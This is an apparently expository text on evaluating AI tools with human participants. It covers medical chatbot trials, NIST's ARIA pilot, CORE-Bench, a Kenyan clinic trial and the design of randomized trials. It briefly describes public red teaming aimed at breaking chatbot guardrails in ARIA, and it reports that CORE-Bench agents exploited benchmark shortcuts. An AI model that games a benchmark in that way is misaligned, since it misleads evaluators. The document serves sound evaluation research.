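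Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 percent of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. An experiment in which a language model played the patient did not predict the human results well either.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap itself. Some scenarios had few matching exam questions. Tinnitus had six, so a single answer moved the score by 17 points, and that much noise can hide a real relationship. The exam questions also described different patients from those in the scenarios. In ChatBench, which tested the model alone and with users on the same questions, the correlation was moderate. Still, a health service could not have used these exam scores to predict which illnesses a chatbot would handle badly with the public.

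### Better questions, clearer advice or trained users

If users leave out important symptoms, the obvious remedy is for the model to ask about them. Doctors get most of what they need this way. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Chatbots tend to answer before asking questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people brought their own health questions to two chatbots. An ordinary one asked a clarifying question in 8 percent of its first replies, while one designed to seek context did so in 87.7 percent. Participants did not clearly prefer either one for a future search.

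Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested whether such questions improve diagnosis. The Google researchers put an experimental chatbot in the Fitbit health app and randomly assigned users with real symptoms to one of five versions. In total, 13,917 people completed a conversation. The base version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with few instructions, let users decide what to mention. The other four drew out more information. Two covered the standard topics medical students learn to ask about, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse, and two let the model choose its own questions.

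Each version produced a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as accurate if one of its top five entries matched the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a health professional. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the base version, and each of the four outperformed it. The versions with standard questions reached 77.5 percent and those with the model's own questions 72.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The study assigned the versions at random, so it is good evidence that an interview recovers information users would otherwise leave out. But only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong or out of date.

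Breda's team also had clinicians read a sample of 517 conversations, judge whether each contained enough information for a diagnosis, and write their own lists of diagnoses. The chatbot's lists were more accurate than the clinicians', although the clinicians could not ask their own questions. The same method could separate two causes that the Oxford figures combine. If clinicians cannot diagnose a case from the transcript, the conversation probably lacks the necessary information. If they can diagnose a case that the model missed, the model made the error.

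*SymptomAI* does not measure the participant's decision. A list of five diagnoses can count as a success even if the reader picks the wrong one, and the Oxford participants did badly at choosing among suggestions. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users. That explains only part of the fall, since more than half of it came after a relevant condition had appeared in the conversation.

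To reduce that later loss, the model has to make its advice easier to use. A general practitioner who co-authored the Oxford trial writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they gave their final answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbots' advice on how urgently to seek care, describes a similar problem. In its example, a dizzy user gets a long reply that mixes several kinds of advice. The model needs more information before it can advise properly, but it asks for it only at the end, where the user could easily miss the question.

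A reply could instead begin with the most likely or most dangerous condition and a single recommended action. This would help only if the model ranked the possibilities correctly, but two-thirds of the conditions the Oxford models suggested were wrong. *CARE-Bench* evaluates only the replies, so a trial would still need to test whether people act on the clearer ones.

Training users is the least promising of the three remedies. A short guide could teach people to describe all their symptoms at once, ask open questions and request a ranking, but it could not easily teach them which symptoms matter. People consult a chatbot partly because they don't know this. For example, the participant who left out the sudden onset of the headache had no reason to think it changed the diagnosis.

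Researchers can check each remedy against the stage it is supposed to improve. A better interview should raise the share of conversations in which a relevant condition comes up. When one does come up, a clearer ranking should make the user more likely to name it afterwards. If researchers measure only the final decision, they may miss an improvement at one stage because of a failure at another.

### Objections to the trial

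The participants were not ill. They had only read about symptoms such as a stiff neck, and they had little to lose from a wrong answer. Bean and colleagues reply that written cases avoid putting patients at risk and give every group the same problem. They acknowledge that this leaves out the stress and urgency of real illness, and propose moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in the simpler ones. Using healthy participants could bias the results in either direction. Real patients have a stronger reason to be thorough and can answer questions about symptoms that no scenario mentions, but they may also be frightened or in pain.

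In the heise article, Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, calls the comparison with the models alone somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote the prompts. Doctors had carefully prepared the text that the models received, but participants had read the same text, so the comparison still measures what people failed to pass on or use. However, a patient at home has no such text, so 94.9 percent is not a realistic target for any chatbot that has to rely on what patients say.

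Another complaint is that the models were already old when the results appeared. Adam Mahdi, who leads the Oxford lab, argues in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models were so accurate in 2024 that better medical knowledge would hardly have helped. His reply is good for diagnosis but less convincing for the course of action, which the models got right only 56.3 percent of the time on average. Newer models might also hold better conversations even if their medical knowledge is no better. The general practitioner writing for Gavi says studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The trial report is more cautious, stating that it is unclear whether benchmark gains will carry over to users.

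The control group was free to search, so the chatbots were compared with sources that included the NHS website, which is free and written for patients. The chatbots might have helped people who would otherwise have had no help. Bean and colleagues chose this comparison because it reflects what people already do at home. Not everyone kept to their assigned sources, so the researchers interpret the result as the effect of telling people to use a chatbot. Search engines made limited use of AI summaries in 2024, so AI probably had little influence on the control group.

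### Trials with newer models and real patients

It is still unclear whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed. The Fitbit study shows that a chatbot can get more information out of people with real symptoms. However, the study had no group without AI, and its chatbot was built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not much newer than the models in the Oxford study.

*SymptomAI* is a research prototype, and ordinary chatbots may not interview people the same way. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests models in medical consultations based on health records, nearly all models failed to cover the patient's past medical history in more than 90 percent of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed most often, at 99.1 percent. The consultations did not involve members of the public, but the results give little reason to think that newer models take a full history without special instructions.

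Google has also tested a diagnostic chatbot called AMIE on patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Safety supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one, which is encouraging about safety under close supervision. However, the study cannot estimate uplift because every patient used AMIE. The patients were also going to see a professional anyway, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide whether to see one.

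A trial in China is much closer to the Oxford design. Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials, lists a target of 6,360 adults and a completion date of July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 short cases and, without help, gave a diagnosis and a level of urgency. They then answered again using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The researchers also gave the cases to the models alone and to 33 doctors, so they can calculate scores for the AI alone, users alone and users with the AI, and compare the chatbot with the search engine.

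The record, last updated in November 2025, contains no results. Under its rules, the researchers exclude people in the DeepSeek group who finish in under six minutes and people in the search group who finish in under three. The stricter limit could remove more careless participants from the DeepSeek group, making the two groups differ and the results harder to interpret.

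## Setting up a realistic scenario

A scenario is the user, goal, tools, time, incentives and surroundings that researchers choose when they test a system. The further it departs from real use, the more it biases the result, often in a direction researchers can predict. For example, the Oxford participants assessed illnesses they did not have, and ChatBench's users could not paste in the question. The researchers had good reasons for both decisions, but either could have changed the results.

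### Eight choices and how they bias results

Participants should resemble the people who will use the system. Skilled participants tend to write better prompts and spot more mistakes, so testing them overstates how well the public would do with the model. They also do better without the model, which can make uplift look smaller than it would be for the public. In a study of misuse, testing only novices understates what a trained person could do. Few of the 21 studies reviewed in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* recruited a specific population or justified their choice of participants.

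The wording of the goal can give participants a question they would otherwise have to think of themselves. A participant told to find out whether a drug interacts with alcohol knows to ask about it, whereas a patient at home might never think to. Tests with such precise goals overstate performance. Researchers can let participants bring their own goals instead, but then there is often no correct answer to score against.

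Both the person and the model need the tools they would have in practice. Uplift looks too large if participants without AI lose their usual search engine. A model's scaffold is the software that lets it run code, read files and work through a task in many steps, and testing with only one scaffold can badly underestimate the model. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues found in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 51 percent of a set of research-coding tasks with one scaffold and 95 percent with another.

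Time limits can make the benefit of AI look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose everyone needs two hours for a task with AI and four without, and the limit is three hours. A study that counts completed tasks would report an enormous uplift, because everyone would finish with AI and no one would without it, although everyone would have finished given four hours. A study that measures time would understate the speed-up, because it would record the group without AI as taking three hours instead of four.

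People with little at stake may accept an answer they would have checked if their own money or health depended on it, so weak incentives can make over-reliance look worse than it is. Researchers can also push people to use the model more than they normally would. If participants have to consult a good model, it will look more useful than it would in a workplace where busy staff can ignore it.

The interface affects how often people use a tool. *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* (Thitu, 2025) describes an AI tool at a chain of Kenyan clinics. In early versions, clinicians had to ask for its advice, and few did because asking interrupted their work. Adoption improved once the tool ran automatically. A test that shows every participant the advice therefore overstates the benefit of a product that users have to open themselves.

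A trial of an old model usually understates both the usefulness and the danger of its successor, but updating the scaffold can make a model perform worse. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40 percent higher with one version of Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold for coding, than with a later version. With the later version, the model ran fewer commands and wrote about a quarter as much. Evaluators therefore need to record which version of the scaffold they used, as well as which model.

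Finally, evaluators choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Testing without them shows what someone could get from the model after bypassing them, but it overstates the risk from ordinary users. If the safeguards stay on, the test understates the risk from anyone who can get around them. Safeguards can also block legitimate requests, so switching them off may make the product look more useful than the released version will be.

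### Four settings, from benchmark to field trial

Researchers can test a system in four broad settings, from least to most realistic: a benchmark item, a role-played case, a real task under observation, and a field trial. With each step toward realism, researchers give up some control.

With a benchmark item, evaluators control everything the model receives. They can ask the same question 50 times, as Chang's team did, and measure how much the answers vary. In a role-played case, such as the Oxford scenarios, researchers still choose the facts and know the right answer, but participants decide what to tell the model. Their descriptions vary, so a study needs many participants to average out the differences.

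When people do a real task under observation, researchers may no longer know the right answer, and some tasks turn out much harder than others. The researchers can still decide who uses the AI, for how long and on what equipment. A laboratory trial in which novices attempt biology procedures is one example of this kind of study.

Researchers lose much of that remaining control in a field trial. Staff change shifts, colleagues share advice, some people ignore the tool, and the outcome depends on many things besides AI. Most of these problems make a real effect harder to detect, so unless a field trial is large, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

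### ARIA: three tests of the same application

NIST has tried to combine several kinds of test in a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether an application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to break its safeguards, and in field testing, people use it as they normally would.

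Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet, and in Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel information.

These subjects are deliberately harmless. In its red-teaming instructions, NIST (2025) explains that TV spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, and false travel information for any case where a model confidently states something untrue. Members of the public could therefore attack the applications without learning anything dangerous. However, developers presumably work much harder to block instructions for making weapons than to block TV spoilers, so the results may not carry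 over to dangerous information.

All three levels of testing used the same meal planner. Model testing used a script with requests for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs, then for versions suited to a vegetarian, someone with nut allergies and a patient with celiac disease. Red teamers tried to get prohibited ingredients into a recipe. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the red-teaming event was open to any adult living in the United States and that 457 people enrolled. Field testers planned a meal around their own diet or preferences and then filled in a questionnaire.

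Expert annotators then assessed 508 dialogues. They counted a guardrail as broken if the application released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. This was often hard to judge, even for television plots, and the annotators could not decide in 111 of 741 such judgments.

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three examples, which draw on 196 sessions and on questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

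| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each row covers a different application doing a different task, so the scores can't be used to rank the applications. Within a row, though, the scores differ between levels of testing. Of the levels, scripted testing found the least risk in the travel and television applications but the most in the meal planner. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed problems that experts noticed in the scripted test, that the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble what people ask.

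The detailed scores suggest the first explanation is incomplete. Experts also annotated the meal planner's conversations with field testers and scored them 3.56, while the testers gave them 2.03. Users therefore seem to have missed some problems, but the experts' score was still far below the 6.30 they gave the scripted test. The scripted score came from a small sample, so chance may also have contributed to the difference.

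The overall score is the highest of the three. A developer who saw only the meal planner's 6.30 might conclude that the planner served its users badly, even though that score came entirely from the script.

ARIA's field testing resembles a role-played case more than a field trial. The instructions began "Suppose you want to plan a meal", and NIST describes the conditions as "pseudo-real world". The pilot had no control arm, so it cannot estimate uplift. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification program. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for evaluations in the same style.

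### CORE-Bench: real papers and a three-hour limit

The CORE-Bench Hard benchmark tests whether an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) can reproduce a research paper's results from its code and data. By 2026 the best agents had nearly perfect scores. When Nadgir and colleagues examined the agents' logs, they found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In one task, an agent could guess the label of a line on a graph from its color, because the plotting software assigns colors in a fixed order. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the top agent still scored 100 percent and the next four each scored 97.4 percent.

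The benchmark could no longer separate the best agents by accuracy, and it had never measured how much they help a researcher. The team therefore ran a small randomized study on 20 real papers, half award-winning machine learning papers and half social science papers. For each paper, participants tried to reproduce one published result.

The five participants were co-authors on the study, and all had master's degrees in data science. Each attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five without, for a total of 50 sessions. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and one without, and nobody worked on a paper they had seen during selection. The agent was GPT-5.4 running in Codex CLI, instructed to stop and ask for help after two or three failed attempts at the same error. In the manual sessions, participants could search the web but not use generative AI, and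 they added "-ai" to their Google searches to suppress AI summaries. Every session had a three-hour limit.

To allow for hard papers and slow workers, the researchers fitted this model:

log(duration) = α + β × manual + paper effect + researcher effect + error

The variable "manual" is 1 for a session without the agent and 0 for a session with it. Because the model uses the logarithm of duration, e^β is the ratio of manual session length to agent session length. The estimate of β was 0.7485, so manual sessions lasted about e^0.7485 = 2.11 times as long. With only five participants, this estimate is imprecise, and the reported standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 for the ratio.

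The time limit makes this speed-up an underestimate. Five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit, but none of the agent sessions did. The analysis counted those five as 180 minutes, although the work was unfinished. Suppose a paper takes 90 minutes with the agent and would take 300 without it. The true ratio is 3.3, but the recorded ratio would be 180 divided by 90, or 2.

We can't say by how much without knowing how long the five sessions would have taken. If each had needed six hours, the average logarithm for manual sessions would rise by about 0.2 × log 2, or 0.14, and the estimated ratio would be roughly 2.4.

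Other parts of the design may have inflated the speed-up. The participants were testing their own hypothesis and knew when they had the agent, so they may have worked differently without meaning to. The study also measured speed, not correctness. For 18 of the 20 papers, at least one attempt matched the published result, but the team had no independently verified answers to check the results against.

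In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did everything after the participant started it, so the study mostly measured what happens when a researcher delegates the task. In those 19 sessions, the agent at least partly resolved all but 2 of 114 obstacles, such as missing software, while people working manually on the same papers left 11 of 60 unresolved. But someone who reproduces a paper by hand also learns how its code and data work, and comparing completion times does not measure that benefit.

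### AI Consult: a field trial in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, the tool that Thitu describes, has had a much larger test with patients at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. It uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports on a first study, which OpenAI and Penda published in July 2025. Across nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, diagnostic errors fell by 16 percent and treatment errors by 13 percent with the tool.

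Fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published in 2026, tested whether the tool affected patients' health. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The patients saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. They did not randomize individual patients because an officer who alternated between the two might apply what they had learned from the tool to patients seen without it.

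The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. However, the two arms were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one, officers with the tool saw 90 patients and control officers saw 585, while at another they saw 329 and 24. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit, though a modest effect is still possible and a large one is unlikely.

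The officers' records did improve. Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74 percent higher with the tool, while the odds for the treatment plan were 71 percent higher. Some of this improvement could reflect better notes rather than better care, because the experts could judge only what an officer wrote down.

Officers often followed the tool's good advice only partly or not at all. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 92 percent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. In 72 percent of cases, the experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Officers in the clinics were free to ignore the tool, so a laboratory study that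 required them to respond to every warning could have missed this.

The trial ran in working clinics, where officers from both arms shared buildings and could discuss cases. A configuration error also briefly gave some control officers access to the tool, and the team excluded 306 patients who had seen officers from both arms. Any mixing between the arms would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so the tool had less room to improve care than it would at a clinic with weaker supervision.

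Treatment failure was also rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a modest effect hard to detect. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, totaling 33 in the whole trial. Reviewers attributed none of them to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in deaths and admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

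Two weeks may be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with prompting a referral. The infant turned out to have a heart defect. If Njeri had sent the child home, the mistake might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days.

### A completed specification

Suppose a city housing office plans to add a chatbot called RentGuide to its website to help tenants who receive an eviction notice. Both the chatbot and the study below are invented. The office wants to know whether tenants choose the right next step and meet the deadline, and how often wrong advice leads them to miss it. Someone could lose their home because of a mistake, so the office starts with role-played cases and will consider a field trial only if the results are good.

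| Choice | Specification | Likely remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Participants receive a realistic printed notice and act as the tenant. | Nobody is frightened or distracted, so performance may look too good. |
| User | The study recruits 400 renters from the city, including people who read English as a second language, and randomly assigns half to each arm. | Volunteers may cope better with official letters than tenants in crisis, which overstates performance. |
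| Goal | "You found this letter on your door. Decide what to do." Participants write down their next step and its deadline. | The instruction makes everyone read the letter, which some tenants would put off. Performance may look too good. |
| Help and tools | Both arms can use a search engine and the office's website. Only the treatment arm has RentGuide. | Participants cannot call a friend or a tenants' union. If that hurts the control arm more, uplift will look too large. |
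| Time | Sessions last up to 60 minutes, after a pilot in which nearly everyone finished within 40. | If slow readers in the control arm run out of time, uplift in correct answers will look too large. |
| Incentives | Participants receive $25, plus $10 for a correct step and deadline. | The bonus matters less than a home, so people may check the advice too little. This overstates over-reliance. |
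| Interface | Participants use the website on their own phones. RentGuide sits behind its normal button, and using it is optional. | People who know they are in a study may open it more often than real tenants, which overstates its use. |
| Model version | The office tests the exact model, instructions and search tools it plans to release, and freezes them during the study. | A later update could make the results too optimistic or too pessimistic. |
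| Safeguards | Safeguards stay on. A separate red team tries to make RentGuide help a landlord write a fake notice, with safeguards on and then off. | The main study understates the risk from people who set out to misuse the chatbot. |
| Scoring | Two housing lawyers score the answers without knowing which arm they came from, and count missed deadlines separately. | A correct written answer does not prove that a tenant would act on it, so the benefit may look too large. |

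## Designs that isolate the effect of AI access

In the hypothetical RentGuide study, 200 renters are randomly assigned to get the chatbot, so the housing office can attribute any clear difference between the arms to the chatbot. This works only if researchers randomize the right unit, give the control arm a sensible alternative and keep the arms separate. Language models make all three harder, as METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found when it tried to repeat its trial of software developers.

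### Two possible outcomes, one observed

Researchers can normally observe only one of a participant's two possible results, Y(1) with the AI or Y(0) without it. Suppose they could see both for four developers doing the same task.

| Developer | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| B | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | −1 |

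If the developers choose for themselves, A and B might use the AI because they expect to gain from it. They would average 6.5 hours, while C and D would average 3 without it, so the AI would seem to add 3.5 hours. If researchers pick the two users at random, there are six possible pairs. Any one pair can still give a misleading answer, but the average difference across all six is exactly −1. With Z equal to 1 for people assigned to the AI and 0 for everyone else, and E standing for an average, the general rule is:

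average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

Researchers can calculate the right-hand side from the results of the two arms. The average does hide C, whom the AI slows down.

The rule also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on whether anyone else has the AI, and that everyone who gets the AI gets the same version.

### Randomizing people, tasks or teams

The simplest design assigns each person to work either with or without AI, but differences in ability add a lot of noise to this between-person comparison. In a within-person comparison, each participant works both with and without AI, so ability largely cancels out. If participants' results in the two conditions correlate at r, a within-person study needs only (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a between-person study for the same precision, or a quarter as many when r is 0.5.

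The weakness of within-person designs is that the first condition can affect the second. In ChatBench's answer-first condition, people always answered alone before they opened the chat, so seeing the question a second time might have helped them even without AI. Researchers can avoid this by giving each person a list of different tasks and randomly deciding whether they can use AI on each one, but lessons may still carry over between tasks. A programmer who learns a trick from the AI on Monday can use it unaided on Tuesday, which makes the AI look less useful than it is. If a task takes weeks to learn, researchers usually have to assign different people to each arm.

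When participants work closely together, researchers can randomize whole teams, classes or clinics, so that advice circulates only among people in the same arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomization according to how effects could spread between participants. The price is a larger sample, because teammates resemble one another and each additional member tells researchers less than a stranger would. The required sample grows by a factor of

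1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of a team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' results. For teams of five and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4.

Companies could also get useful comparisons from releasing a tool in stages, which they often do anyway, according to an expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed. If server capacity or geography determines who gets the tool first, those still waiting can serve as a control group. This design is weaker than random assignment because regions can differ, but the comparison involves the people who will actually use the tool.

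### What the control arm gets

Suppose 10 percent of novices complete a hard task with a new model, compared with 1 percent without any tools, 5 percent with web search, and 9 percent with last year's model. The new model's uplift is then 9, 5 or 1 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

Different control arms answer different questions. A control arm without tools shows how much people get from the model in total, which seldom matters for a decision because almost everyone has a search engine. A control arm with web search shows what AI adds to the information already available. A control arm with an older model suits a company deciding whether to pay for an upgrade, or an evaluator who wants to know how much a new release adds to an existing risk.

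The boundary between these alternatives is blurry. One of the experts in Paskov's study noted that programmers had automatic code completion long before Copilot, Microsoft's AI coding assistant, so even those working "without AI" had automated help. Search engines now include AI too. Researchers therefore have to list each tool the control arm may use.

Comparing a model with the previous one also has a drawback, which another expert called the "boiling frog" problem. If each of ten releases raises the success rate by one percentage point, no single comparison looks alarming, even though the rate has risen by ten points.

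A control arm without AI can also become a different baseline over time, even if its rules stay the same. *cyborg evals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who have come to depend on language models now work more slowly without them than engineers did before such models existed. If so, a trial today can still measure what people would lose if they suddenly lost access to AI, but it would overstate how much faster they are with AI than their predecessors were without it.

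### How many participants a trial needs

The choice of control arm also affects the size of the trial, because small differences are hard to tell from chance. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, researchers need roughly this many people in each arm:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value of a depends on the significance threshold. It is 1.96 for the usual threshold of 0.05 and 2.81 for the stricter 0.005. The value of b depends on power, the chance that the trial will detect a difference of this size if it exists. For 80 percent power, b is 0.84.

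Telling 5 percent from 10 percent at the 0.05 threshold takes about 430 people per arm. In the formula, (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85 and the term in square brackets is 0.1375. Their product is then divided by the squared difference between the two rates, 0.05², or 0.0025. At the 0.005 threshold, the same comparison takes about 730 people per arm. The table gives the numbers for all three control arms in the example.

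| Control arm | Success without and with the new model | People per arm, 0.05 threshold | People per arm, 0.005 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% and 10% | about 100 | about 160 |
| Web search | 5% and 10% | about 430 | about 730 |
| Older model | 9% and 10% | about 13,500 | about 22,900 |

If a trial has 55 people in each arm, about the size of the median trial in Paskov's interviews, and the control arm's success rate is 5 percent, the treatment arm's rate would have to be about 23 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size could easily miss a doubling from 5 to 10 percent, so a finding of "no significant uplift" would be weak reassurance.

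The calculation also narrows the dispute over statistical strictness between *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues to how a borderline result should be interpreted. In this example, a 0.05 threshold with 95 percent power requires about 715 people per arm, almost the same as the 730 needed for a 0.005 threshold with 80 percent power.

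### When participants don't keep to their group

Keeping a control group from using a chatbot is harder than keeping it from taking an experimental drug, because anyone can open a chatbot. One expert told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating in trials of language models than in drug trials, especially when the control group has internet access. People in the treatment group may also ignore the AI.

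Suppose a fifth of the control arm secretly uses the model and a fifth of the treatment arm never opens it. If the true success rates are 5 percent without the model and 10 percent with it, the control arm will score 6 percent and the treatment arm 9 percent. The measured effect shrinks from 5 points to 3, and the trial would need about 1,200 people per arm instead of 430 to detect it.

Researchers can analyze such a trial by assignment or by adherence. Analysis by assignment, which medical researchers call intention-to-treat, keeps everyone in their randomly assigned arm and gives the 3 points. This is a fair estimate of the effect of offering the model rather than withholding it.

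The obvious way to analyze by adherence is to drop everyone who broke the rules or to compare actual users with actual non-users. But people decide for themselves whether to break the rules. If the weakest control participants are the ones who cheat, dropping them leaves a stronger control group and makes the AI look worse than it is. A safer method starts from the result by assignment and divides it by the difference in use between the arms:

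effect of use = effect of assignment / (share using AI in treatment arm − share using AI in control arm)

In the example, this is 3 / (0.8 − 0.2), or 5 points. The result applies to people whose use of the AI depended on their assignment. It requires that assignment had no effect except through use, and that being assigned to use the AI didn't stop anyone who would otherwise have used it.

The effect of assignment matters most to an employer considering buying licenses, because some of its staff will also ignore the tool. The effect of use is more relevant to misuse, because a determined attacker will use the chatbot.

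Preventing cheating is still better than correcting for it afterward. The experts' suggestions included restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules for the two arms. They also suggested an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Researchers can then exclude the affected data, although this has the same problem as any other exclusion based on behavior.

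### Which problems are specific to language models

Experts described nine problems to Paskov and colleagues, who sorted them by how much each stems from the nature of language models. The ratings are the researchers' own judgment, and only one of the 16 experts worked for an AI company.

They rated only one problem, unannounced changes to the model during the study, as native to language models, meaning earlier trials offer little precedent for it. An expert preparing a cybersecurity trial noticed that the "same exact model" had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the treatment arm at once, the comparison between arms remains fair, but the result reflects a product that was changing over months. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, they have received different treatments.

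Other online software also updates mid-trial, so "native" may be slightly too strong. Unlike those updates, a silent change to a language model can alter its answers on any task. Researchers can request a fixed version, but only the developer can guarantee that it stays the same.

The team rated four more problems as familiar but transformed, because the standard remedies no longer work well enough. Two are the choice of control arm and the leakage of AI between arms. A third is that participants differ in their skill with AI and keep improving. An expert from an AI company said that a complete novice might show little uplift today but succeed with the same tool after six months of practice. Researchers can test participants' skill beforehand and balance the arms on it, or train everyone. Training makes the sample more uniform, but the study then measures the effect of AI access for trained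 users.

Unlike patients given a placebo, participants know whether they are using a chatbot. Those who expect AI to help may try harder with it or trust it too much. Hiding the assignments from graders removes the graders' bias but doesn't change participants' expectations. In a study of how people will use a product, those expectations are part of the effect, since real users have them too, but they can distort a measurement of how good the model itself is.

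Paskov's team considered the remaining four problems ordinary, though language models make them worse. Realistic tasks cover only some of the ways to reach a goal, the right participants are hard to recruit, secrecy limits what researchers publish, and results go out of date quickly. Other fields have workable methods for these problems.

### METR's first trial of developers

Early trials of AI coding tools gave everyone the same small exercise. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a basic web server as quickly as possible and gave some of them GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot finished 56 percent faster. This design gives a clean comparison, but the public code that models learn from contains many such servers, and few programmers regularly write one from scratch.

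In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

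The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so splitting one job into several or padding the code could not inflate the measured benefit of AI, as it could in studies that count completed tasks or lines of code. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines but no generative AI. They earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

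The researchers measured the percentage change in time:

S = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. Across 246 tasks, S was +19 percent (95 percent interval: +2 to +39 percent), so the tasks took longer with AI. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the tasks with AI were by chance somewhat harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the 19 percent estimate adjusts for this.

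The developers had expected the opposite. They predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists predicted a cut of 39 percent and machine learning experts 38 percent. These errors make the lack of blinding less worrying than usual. The developers knew when they had AI and reported their own times, but because they expected AI to help, any resulting bias in those times should have made work with AI look faster.

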